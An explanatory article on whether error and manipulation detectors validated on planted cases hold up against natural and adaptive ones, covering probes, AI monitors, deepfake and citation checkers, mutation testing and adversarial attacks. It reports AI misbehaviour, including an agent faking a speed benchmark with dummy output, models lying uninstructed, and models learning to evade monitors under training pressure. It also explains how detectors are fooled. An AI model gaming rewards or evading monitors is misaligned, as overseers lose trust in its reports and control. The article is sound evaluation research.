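# Do detectors tested on planted errors catch natural and adaptive manipulation?

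## What a detector is and how it is tested

In machine learning, a detector is a system that scores a text, an action or a whole model for some kind of error or manipulation, and flags it if the score passes a set level. Universities have run detectors on student essays, conferences run them on reference lists, and AI companies run them on requests to their models. Developers mostly test detectors on cases created for that purpose, and the results can mislead. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a lie detector that almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from lies that models were instructed to tell, but flagged only 2% to 9% of the lies that models told without instruction.

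### What detectors read and what they return

Detectors differ mostly in their inputs. An AI-text detector takes a document and returns a score for how machine-written it looks. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared nine of them. Some use a language model's probabilities, because machine text tends to use words to which such a model assigns high probability. Binoculars, for example, compares a pair of related models. Others are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine writing. A fact-checker takes a claim or a citation and compares it with a database or with what a language model retained from its training.

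A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. The lie detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues is a probe of the simplest kind. It takes the activations from the model's middle layer at the end of an answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is deceptive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Google DeepMind, where they work, has put probes into its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

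A monitor is a detector that checks a model's outputs, actions or activations for misbehaviour. Many monitors are themselves language models. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for such monitors, the monitor receives a task and another model's solution and must judge whether the solution involves misbehaviour.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the input. Backdoor detectors inspect the model, or the inputs that reach it, for signs of one. This is hard because a backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears.

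A reward model, which scores answers, also works as a detector to the extent that it gives bad answers low scores, though developers build it for another purpose. They train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. They then use it to rank answers, or to train a second model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, which makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

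Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives an example involving an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by issuing commands. The agent's task was to make a language model generate text faster. It returned dummy text during the benchmark, and the measured speed rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens (word pieces) per second.

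Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a detector flags a case. A lower threshold catches more manipulated cases but also flags more innocent ones. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of manipulated cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A tester can fix either rate and measure the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the TPR at levels from 60% to 99% and reported the FPR at each. Shill and Nandi fixed the FPR at 1%. They scored half of their unaltered human documents, set the threshold at the score that 99% of these fell below, and tested it on the other half. In that half, the nine detectors together flagged 1.1% of documents in one collection and 0.9% in the other.

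### Why testers plant cases

Innocent cases are usually plentiful, so the FPR is easier to estimate than the TPR. To measure a TPR, the tester needs cases that are known for certain to be manipulated. These can be hard to collect, as *Aligning Autoresearch* found when building HackBench, a test of whether monitors can find reward hacks in the transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The paper first looked for hacks that agents had committed on their own, but agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as invented results.

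The makers therefore planted hacks in real transcripts. For each one, they picked a type of hack from a list and had a language model insert commands that carried it out, then adjust the later terminal output to match. Two other models audited each result, and people settled any disagreements between them. The finished set has 128 transcripts with planted hacks and 41 with natural ones. Planting let the testers choose the type and location of each hack and know exactly which commands were part of it. The location matters a good deal because the median transcript has 264 commands and only one of them is part of a hack.

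*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives agents computer tasks with two planted temptations, a hidden solution and readable test files, and records whether the agent touches them. Every recorded hack is genuine, but the paper acknowledges that planting catches only the hacks the testers planned for, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true one.

Natural cases have their own selection problem. For the 41 natural transcripts in HackBench, a language model screened the agents' work for candidates and people then checked them, so the set excludes any hack the model missed. A monitor that resembles the screening model will probably score better on those 41 than it would on all the hacks that happened.

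### Planted, natural and adaptive cases

Reference lists give an everyday illustration of the kinds of case a detector may meet. Suppose a conference runs a checker for fake citations.

A planted case is a manipulation that a tester creates for a test, using a script, an edit or an instruction. For example, the tester might replace the author list in a real reference with another paper's and see whether the detector flags the change.

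A natural case is one that nobody produced for a test. For example, a chatbot gives a researcher a reference that does not exist, and the researcher cites it without trying to read it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, found 53 with fabricated citations.

An adaptive case is shaped by knowledge of the detector or by feedback from it. For example, someone who knows which fields the checker looks up can tailor a false reference to those fields.

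HALLMARK, a test set for citation checkers, contains all of these. Of its 1,490 false entries, 108 come from real papers, and scripted edits make up most of the rest. Its makers also wrote some entries by hand to get past particular checking strategies. Those entries are adaptive, even though they were made for a test, because knowledge of the checker shaped them. The false entries from real papers usually have several errors at once, which is rare among the scripted edits.

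Adaptive cases can arise without anyone, including the model, intending to evade a detector. For example, a company might train a writing model and deduct reward whenever a citation checker flags a reference. Answers whose false references get past the checker avoid the deduction, so training makes answers like them more common. Hollinsworth and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that models can learn to evade a monitor when training penalises them for its scores. A human evader has a purpose, and perhaps ideas that no training run would find, but has limited time, whereas the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model towards higher reward) may try millions of variants.

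The contrast between planted and natural cases has an older counterpart in image recognition, in research on distribution shifts, which are differences between the mix of cases in one setting and the mix in another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separated synthetic shifts, where testers alter existing pictures with noise, blur or simulated fog, from natural ones, where the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source. Across 204 models, robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. However, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial corruptions predicted natural robustness much better than others did. Both papers studied classifiers that name the object in a picture, so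 their results prove nothing about lie detectors or backdoor scanners, but they do give a reason to measure the carry-over from planted to natural cases rather than assume it.

A detector's validation gap is the difference between its performance on planted cases and its performance on natural or adaptive ones. A detector can have one gap for natural cases and another for adaptive cases, and the two need to be measured separately, because a citation checker might catch most of the citations that chatbots invent by accident and still fail against a forger who has studied the checker.

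### Rankings, thresholds and rare cases

Many studies summarise a detector's performance in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated case above a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUROC needs no threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can hide how a detector performs at the threshold somebody will actually use. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) shows two detectors where the one with the higher AUC performs worse at low false-positive rates, where most real detectors have to operate.

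Shill and Nandi found that AUROC and TPR at a 1% FPR moved in opposite directions for the same detector. They ran machine-written documents through an automatic paraphraser and tested how well Binoculars distinguished them from unaltered human documents. After paraphrasing, the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but the TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%. A university using the 1% threshold would therefore have caught less of the paraphrased text, even though AUROC, the usual summary, suggested that it was easier to detect.

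AUROC can rise even when the detector misses more machine documents. A machine document above the threshold outranks practically every human document. Before paraphrasing, 74% of machine documents were above the threshold, and they contributed about 0.74 to the AUROC. The 26% that the detector missed contributed the remaining 0.11 or so, which means that they outranked, on average, somewhat under half of the human documents. After paraphrasing, the detector missed 32%, but the missed documents now outranked, on average, about four-fifths of the human ones. Paraphrasing had moved low-scoring machine documents up the ranking without lifting them over the threshold, so all of the gain in AUROC came from documents that the detector still failed to flag.

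Even when a detector has a good TPR at a low FPR, the share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are manipulated. For example, a detector with a 1% FPR and the 68% TPR that Binoculars had on paraphrased text might be run on 10,000 innocent documents and 50 manipulated ones. It would flag about 100 innocent documents and 34 manipulated ones, so only about 25% of its flags would be correct.

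| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 manipulated documents | 34 | 16 |
| 10,000 innocent documents | 100 | 9,900 |

Of the 134 flags, 34 are right, or about one in four. A detector that caught all 50 would still be wrong in two flags out of three. To make nine flags in ten correct at the 68% TPR, the detector could afford only about four false alarms in the 10,000, an FPR of 0.04%. The general formula, with π for the base rate, is

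share of flags that are right = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is small, innocent cases far outnumber manipulated ones, so the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the FPR. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%.

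The same calculation has affected real decisions. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applied the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin claimed for its tool to the 75,000 papers that the university had submitted in 2022. Around 750 papers could have been wrongly labelled as partly AI-written. This estimate is a little high because it assumes that none of the papers contained AI writing, but the order of magnitude is right if the claimed rate is accurate.

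Planted test sets tend to make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because testers include far more manipulated cases than users will meet. About 54% of the entries in the main public part of HALLMARK are false. On that mix, the published rates of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that about 92% of its flags are correct. Kim and colleagues put the realistic share of false citations nearer 2%, and at that share only about 16% of the model's flags would be correct. It was still the best of the independent checkers they tested.

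Some newer tests report the realistic figure from the start. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of unethical behaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. By the formula above, a monitor that catches exactly 75% needs an FPR below about 3% to meet the second condition. None of the models met both conditions. The 8% comes from the rate of malicious requests by users, because there was no good figure for how often models misbehave.

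## Why success on planted cases may not carry over

A low base rate makes a detector's flags less reliable but does not change its recall. Recall changes when the manipulated cases in real use differ from those in the test. The test may have a different mix of types or lack some types. The tool that planted the cases may leave a trace that the detector detects instead of the manipulation. The tester may also have chosen a threshold that works only for planted cases.

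### The mix of types

Most detectors catch some types of manipulation more often than others. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each type, weighted by how common the type is:

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w₁ is the share of manipulated cases that are type 1, and r₁ is the detector's recall on that type. Suppose a detector catches 95% of crude manipulations and 20% of subtle ones, and the test contains mostly crude manipulations while users meet mostly subtle ones.

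| | Crude | Subtle | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875 |
| Use | 30% | 70% | 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.425 |

The detector misses one in eight manipulated cases in the test and more than half in use because the mix of manipulation types changes, even though its detection rate for each type stays the same. Planting skews the test toward types that are easy to catch whenever the easiest manipulations to script are also the easiest to catch.

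If the tester publishes the recall for each type, users can put in their own shares and recalculate. That corrects only part of the validation gap. Let w be a type's share in the test and v its share in use, and let r be the recall on planted cases of that type and s the recall on natural ones. The gap then splits into two sums over the types:

test recall − recall in use = Σ (w − v) × r + Σ v × (r − s)

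The first sum is the effect of the mix, and it accounts for the whole gap of 0.45 in the example. The second is the effect of natural cases being harder or easier to catch than planted cases of the same type. Reweighting removes only the first sum. Users need natural cases to calculate the second, and also to find v.

The false-positive rate works the same way, with types of innocent case in place of types of manipulation.

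### Types missing from the test

A test doesn't measure recall on types of manipulation it leaves out. If those types make up 30% of the manipulated cases in use, and the detector catches 87.5% of the others, its overall recall could be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

Detectors of deepfakes (images, video or audio that someone has generated or altered with AI) show how large the gap between planted and natural cases can be. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. Much of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the general public, could submit media they suspected of being fake. Other items were posts that users of the social network X had flagged. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Seven people labelled it by tracing items to their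 original sources where they could and looking for signs of AI generation.

The researchers then ran nine open-source detectors on the collection and compared the results with those on the test sets from the detectors' own papers. Those test sets are mostly fakes made for research.

| Medium | AUROC on original test sets | AUROC on natural cases | Average fall reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 50% |
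| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 48% |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 45% |

The falls are relative to the original score, so a detector that drops from a perfect 1 to 0.5, the score for guessing, has fallen by 50%. The scores of the three video detectors in the table imply a fall closer to 41% than 50%. Most of the nine detectors ended up close to guessing. The best video detector, GenConViT, caught 99% of the fakes in its original tests and 50% of the natural fakes.

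Some of this is due to types of manipulation missing from the older test sets. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the alteration is in the face. In the natural collection, accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and altered faces, and 17% lower on videos with altered objects, places or bodies. Two of the video detectors also did 21% worse on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technology behind OpenAI's video generator Sora. Such clips were rare or absent in the older test sets.

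When Chandra and colleagues trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection, the shortfall on diffusion videos shrank to about 5%. But the retrained detectors still did 35% worse on videos altered outside the face than on other videos, perhaps because they are designed to focus on faces.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of fakes being natural, because the fakes were also newer than those in the old test sets. People also tended to submit items that they could not judge by eye, so hard cases are probably over-represented, and a detector that scanned everything on a social network might do better. The audio results favour detectors that resemble the commercial ones used in labelling, because when labellers could not trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

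Some evidence suggests that a detector's age matters in its own right. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector that their company, BitMind, keeps retraining on new fakes. On images from generators absent from the oldest version's training data, that version had an AUROC of 0.842, while the latest had 0.902. The latest version also scored 0.915 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images, far above the open-source detectors. These are a vendor's results for its own product, but they are consistent with the view that a fixed detector goes out of date as new generators appear.

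Part of the loss on images also came from how the detectors had been retrained. One of the three image detectors puts a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose vision model. After further training in the original study, it labelled every image as fake, for an accuracy of 63%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tried the same approach with three standard vision models, but adjusted the whole network instead of only the classifier and searched for better training settings. They reached 81%, against 82% for the best commercial detector in the original study, so the design did not cause the poor result. However, they trained on 1,161 of the natural images and tested on the other 789. Their result therefore shows that a simple detector trained on natural cases can catch other natural cases from the same period, but not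 that one trained on planted cases can.

### Traces left by the planting tool

A planting tool may mark every case it produces in a way unrelated to the manipulation. A detector that learns the mark will do well on any test made with the same tool, even on cases it has never seen.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found such a mark in images edited by inpainting, where a model fills in a selected part of a photograph with new content. Most current inpainting tools pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds it from that code. The rebuilt picture looks the same but has lost some of its finest detail, such as noise from the camera's sensor. This loss affects the whole picture, including the parts that nobody edited.

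To test whether detectors were responding to the new content or to the lost detail, the researchers made 30,000 sets of three matched images: a real photograph, a standard inpainted version, and a version with the same generated content but no trace of the autoencoder in the rest of the picture. Two commercial detectors, Hive and Sightengine, classified 91% and 93% of images correctly when the fakes were standard edits, but both fell to about 55% when the fakes lacked the trace. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the detectors missed more fakes. Hive caught 83% of the standard edits but 10% of those without the trace.

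Another experiment varied the content and the trace separately. The figures are for one academic detector that had been among the best on standard edits.

| Image | Generated content | Trace outside the edit | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91% |
| Edited image with the real content restored | No | Yes | 88% |
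| Standard edit | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Edit without the trace | Yes | No | 11% |

The detector flagged photographs with no generated content nine times in ten when the trace was present. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed it only the edited area, it was right about 75% of the time, with or without the trace elsewhere in the picture. It could therefore use other evidence, but on whole pictures it seems to have relied on the trace and ignored that evidence.

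Nebioglu and colleagues also blurred the images, added a spot of light, and compressed them as JPEG files. Hive's accuracy stayed at 88% or above in each case, and Sightengine's at 69% or above. Someone who ran only these ordinary robustness tests would have judged Hive robust and Sightengine somewhat less so, and would have missed a weakness that reduced the accuracy of both almost to chance.

Across the 16 systems in the study, those that did best on standard edits lost the most accuracy when the trace was gone. This is partly because a detector already performing at chance has little room to fall. B-Free, which was trained to avoid misleading cues of this sort, kept the highest accuracy, falling from 97% to 81%. But its score was only 56% on the three-quarters of images where the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less.

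The altered images count as adaptive cases because they were made with knowledge of the detectors' weakness, although nobody searched for them by trial and error against the detectors, as a determined opponent might. Some widely used editing programs also leave the unedited part of a photograph unchanged, and two detectors did almost as badly on the ordinary output of these programs, within one to three percentage points. The same weakness can therefore cause detectors to miss natural cases, where nobody is trying to evade them.

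Retraining helped less than it did with deepfakes. Two detectors trained on standard edits scored 95% and 98% on new standard edits but below 60% on edits without the trace. Training on edits without the trace raised the best score to 75%.

Text and code could carry similar traces. For example, if one language model writes all the planted errors in a test, a detector may learn that model's habits of phrasing. The autoencoder experiment suggests running innocent cases through the planting tool without planting anything, then checking whether the detector flags them.

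### Thresholds set on planted cases

A detector can also fail in use even when it ranks cases as well as it did in testing. Suppose every planted fake in a test scores above 0.8 and every real image scores below 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 then separates them perfectly. If natural fakes score between 0.3 and 0.4, the detector still ranks every fake above every real image, so its AUROC is still 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, it catches none of the natural fakes.

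Something similar happened in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 36 systems on 100 images chosen for their difficulty. The 79 fakes came from research collections, consumer apps and unknown sources, so the set mixes planted and natural cases. Every system had to use a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
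| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| DRCT | 0.866 | 35% | 2 of 21 |
| dima806 | 0.655 | 100% | 19 of 21 |

TruthScan ranked fakes above real images 92% of the time but still missed about two-thirds of the fakes, because its threshold was too high for these images. The last detector in the table flagged nearly everything because its threshold was far too low. A TruthScan customer could catch more fakes by lowering the threshold, but would need labelled cases from their own use to know how far to lower it. The 21 real images in the test are too few to determine this, since even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate as high as 13%.

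Lowering the threshold does not help much when a detector's highest scores don't separate fakes from real items well. The BitMind detector had an AUROC of 0.822 on the natural videos of Deepfake-Eval-2024, above the 0.79 of the best commercial system in the original study. Miyachi and Uys found that it caught 24% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Testers can overstate a detector's performance by choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the test cases and then reporting that result, because some of the fit will be luck. The usual remedy is to set the threshold on one half of the cases and measure performance on the other half, as Shill and Nandi did with human documents. This removes the luck, but if both halves come from the same planting tool, they share its mix of error types and its traces, so the threshold may still be wrong for natural cases.

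### Estimating how many cases a detector missed

A tester who knows a detector's recall can estimate how many manipulations it missed. This estimate can be badly wrong if the recall was measured on planted cases, as programmers had reason to suspect by the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of inserting known errors into a program and counting how many a tester finds. The method comes from estimating wild animal populations, where researchers tag some animals, release them, and see what share of a later catch is tagged.

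The estimate is

natural cases in total = natural cases found ÷ recall on planted cases

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 planted cases and also finds 45 natural ones. If the tester assumes the same 90% recall on natural cases, the estimated total is 45 ÷ 0.90 = 50, so about five remain undetected. But if recall on natural cases is only 45%, the true total is 45 ÷ 0.45 = 100, and 55 remain undetected, eleven times the estimated five. The tester can't detect this error from the counts, because they are the same in both situations. In general, the estimated total divided by the true total equals the recall on natural cases divided by the recall on planted cases. A company would face the same problem if it planted known misbehaviour in the traffic its monitor watches and used the share caught to estimate how much the monitor had missed.

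The simplest model in the 1977 report explicitly assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which the report warns "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". If a tester can find only the easier errors, the estimate covers only those. Other models in the report sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each category, which amounts to applying the mixture formula. These models work only if the tester can tell which category an error belongs to.

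Small numbers add another source of error. In one of the report's examples, a program has 100 errors, of which 20 are known, and a tester finds 25. If five of those 25 are among the known errors, the estimated total is 100, which is correct. If six are, the estimate is 83, and if four are, it is 125.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions directly. The experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Some planted errors and some natural ones were very hard to find, which supported the idea that the two groups are roughly alike in difficulty. But errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, and planted errors occasionally corrected natural ones.

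### How well planted software faults stand in for real ones

Software testers have since compared planted and natural errors on a much larger scale. Their planted errors are mutants, copies of a program with one small, automatically generated change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" in place of a "greater than". The detector is the program's test suite, the set of automatic checks that developers run on it. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches.

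In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants of the same programs. For each bug, they compared the test suite with and without the developers' new test that exposed it. If adding the test also caught more mutants, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants. They found such coupling for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% or so would have required new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among mutants, mostly because the developers had chosen a wrong algorithm or written code that they should have left out. These bugs are missing types in the terms used above, so generating more mutants would not supply them.

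Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores generally caught more real bugs. For 182 of the 194 bugs that allowed a comparison, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites had run. This is good evidence that mutation scores can be used to tell which of two test suites is better. It does not mean that a suite that catches 80% of mutants will catch 80% of bugs, and the researchers did not interpret the scores that way.

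This study's results call for caution, partly because its natural cases are all bugs that developers had noticed, fixed and could reproduce with a test, so it leaves out bugs that nobody found. The answer also depends on how strictly coupling is defined. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real bugs on a graded scale. About half of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a bug.

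Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that mutants were about as hard to detect as real bugs, while errors planted by hand seemed to be harder. A test suite scored on hand-planted errors would then look worse than it is at catching real bugs. The evidence is thin, however. As Just and colleagues point out, only one of the eight programs in that study contained real bugs, and a later replication with a different tool found only a weak correlation on that program.

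### Which planted changes predict natural ones

Results in image recognition are less encouraging. In the main study, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of artificial corruption. Comparing raw scores on new pictures would have been misleading, because models that do better on ordinary pictures also tend to do better on pictures from new sources. For example, one model might score 80% on the standard test and 75% on new pictures, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on new pictures but drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

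The researchers therefore took the 78 models that had no special robustness training and fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on new pictures from its accuracy on the standard test. They counted only the difference from that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy that the line predicts

Using this measure, they found that robustness to artificial changes seldom carries over. Most methods that made models resistant to such changes left them on or near the line. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but the best such models were only one to two percentage points above the line on new pictures, and one trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

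The one partial exception was models trained on adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes calculated to fool a model. On two collections of near-identical video frames, these models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line. But the training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and overall it made a common type of model slightly less accurate on one collection and much less accurate on the other.

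Whether success on planted cases carries over depends partly on which changes are planted. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 artificial corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and changes of lighting or colour. Two corruptions went into the same category if training a model on one also tended to protect it against the other. They then built thousands of test sets from these categories and measured how closely the results on each set tracked the results on five natural collections across 21 models.

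Test sets with more varied corruptions correlated more strongly with a natural collection called ImageNet-A. Among sets of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 for those that drew on two categories and 0.70 for those that drew on all six categories. Sets with three corruptions from each category reached 0.73, which means that the planted test accounts for about half of the variation between models on the natural one. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, because Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy without subtracting a predicted value.

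Whether the new sets did better depended on the test images. On ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating the steps that produced the original test, one existing set of corruptions had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the best new set. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, that existing set had a correlation of only 0.44, while the new ones reached 0.71.

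## Testing a detector against an opponent who adapts

Planted changes can predict how a detector will do on natural cases because natural cases don't depend on the detector. An opponent's cases do. In the earlier example, a detector caught 95% of crude manipulations and 20% of subtle ones, so its overall recall depended on the mix. An opponent who discovers this will use only subtle manipulations, so the average over types gives way to the lowest recall on any one type:

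recall against an opponent who knows the rates = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

Recall then falls to 20%. It can fall further, because 20% is an average over subtle manipulations and the opponent can look for the ones the detector misses most often. Reweighting the test results cannot correct for this, since it would need results for manipulations nobody has tried yet.

A system's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an opponent who searches for one may find it quickly.

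### What the opponent knows and may spend

A test against an opponent needs a threat model, a statement of the opponent's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a citation checker, the opponent's goal might be to get a false reference accepted, and the opponent might know which databases the checker consults. The capabilities would cover how many references the opponent may submit and whether the checker returns a score or only a verdict.

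Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the opponent knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new attack that takes the change into account. Athalye and colleagues also object to artificially low limits on computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to evade is no more robust than one that takes one second.

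### Repeated tries

Most opponents can try more than once. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts, and whether it catches one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that it catches all of n attempts is 0.95ⁿ, so

chance that at least one attempt passes = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% over 20 attempts and 92% over 50. To keep that chance to 5% over 20 attempts, the detector would need to catch about 99.7% of attempts.

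Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be lower or higher. It can be lower because most detectors give the same input the same score every time, and similar inputs tend to get similar scores. In the extreme case, 5% of opponents have a manipulation that always passes and the other 95% have one that never does, so the chance of success stays at 5% however often each opponent tries. The chance can be higher because an opponent who learns from failures will do better on later attempts, especially if the detector returns a score that shows whether a change helped.

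The formula fits best when the detector is random. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined an image classifier that drew new random numbers on each run. It misclassified the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone who kept resubmitting a picture would eventually get an error. Averaging over more random draws would fix this but take more computation.

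The formula also assumes that an opponent can keep trying after being caught. If a company closes an account at the first flag, an opponent with one account has only a 5% chance of getting anything through. A recall figure therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts an opponent can make and what the penalty is for getting caught.

Assuming that detectors fail independently can also make a stack of them look too strong. Two detectors that each miss 5% of attempts would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were unrelated, but an opponent will look for inputs that pass both. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines stacks of safeguards meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of language models. It tests the safeguards against an opponent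 who knows how each one works, and identifies the one safeguard it could not test this way within its budget.

### Scoring each input against its best attack

Testers usually try several attacks and have to combine the results into one figure. They often report recall against the attack that did best overall. Athalye and colleagues recommend instead taking the best attack for each input and averaging over the inputs.

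Suppose a tester tries two attacks on three manipulated inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Missed | Caught | Caught | 67% |
| Attack B | Caught | Missed | Caught | 67% |
| Best attack for each input | Missed | Missed | Caught | 33% |

Each attack alone gets one input past the detector, so a tester who reports the best single attack will put recall at 67%. An opponent who can use both attacks gets two of the three inputs through. If f is 1 when the detector flags an input and 0 when it doesn't, the recommended figure is

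recall = average over inputs x of [ the smallest f(a(x)) over attacks a ]

Per-input recall can never be higher than recall against the best single attack. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often close in practice, presumably because one attack tends to be the strongest on nearly every input. Per-input recall also makes detectors easier to compare. With a separate figure for each attack, one detector may do better against attack A and the other against attack B, so it's unclear which is more robust.

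The rule suits an opponent who can try every attack and see which one passes. An opponent with one try and no feedback would have to guess, and in the example the detector's recall against that opponent would be 67%. If the detector's output varies randomly, some attacks will succeed by luck, so the tester should rerun each successful attack before counting it.

### Ten detectors of altered images

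Much of the evidence on adaptive testing comes from research on adversarial examples in image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took ten detectors for these altered pictures from seven papers and tested them, mostly on handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

The tests used three opponents. The unaware opponent fools the classifier without knowing that a detector is present. The fully informed opponent knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters. The partly informed opponent knows the detector's design and how its developers trained it, but must practise on a copy trained on different data.

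Even against the unaware opponent, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger method of fooling the classifier than the original tests did. For example, one detector caught 99% of the altered pictures that simple methods produced. Against the stronger method, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of unaltered pictures. This loss came from the change of method, not from adaptation, since nobody was trying to evade the detector.

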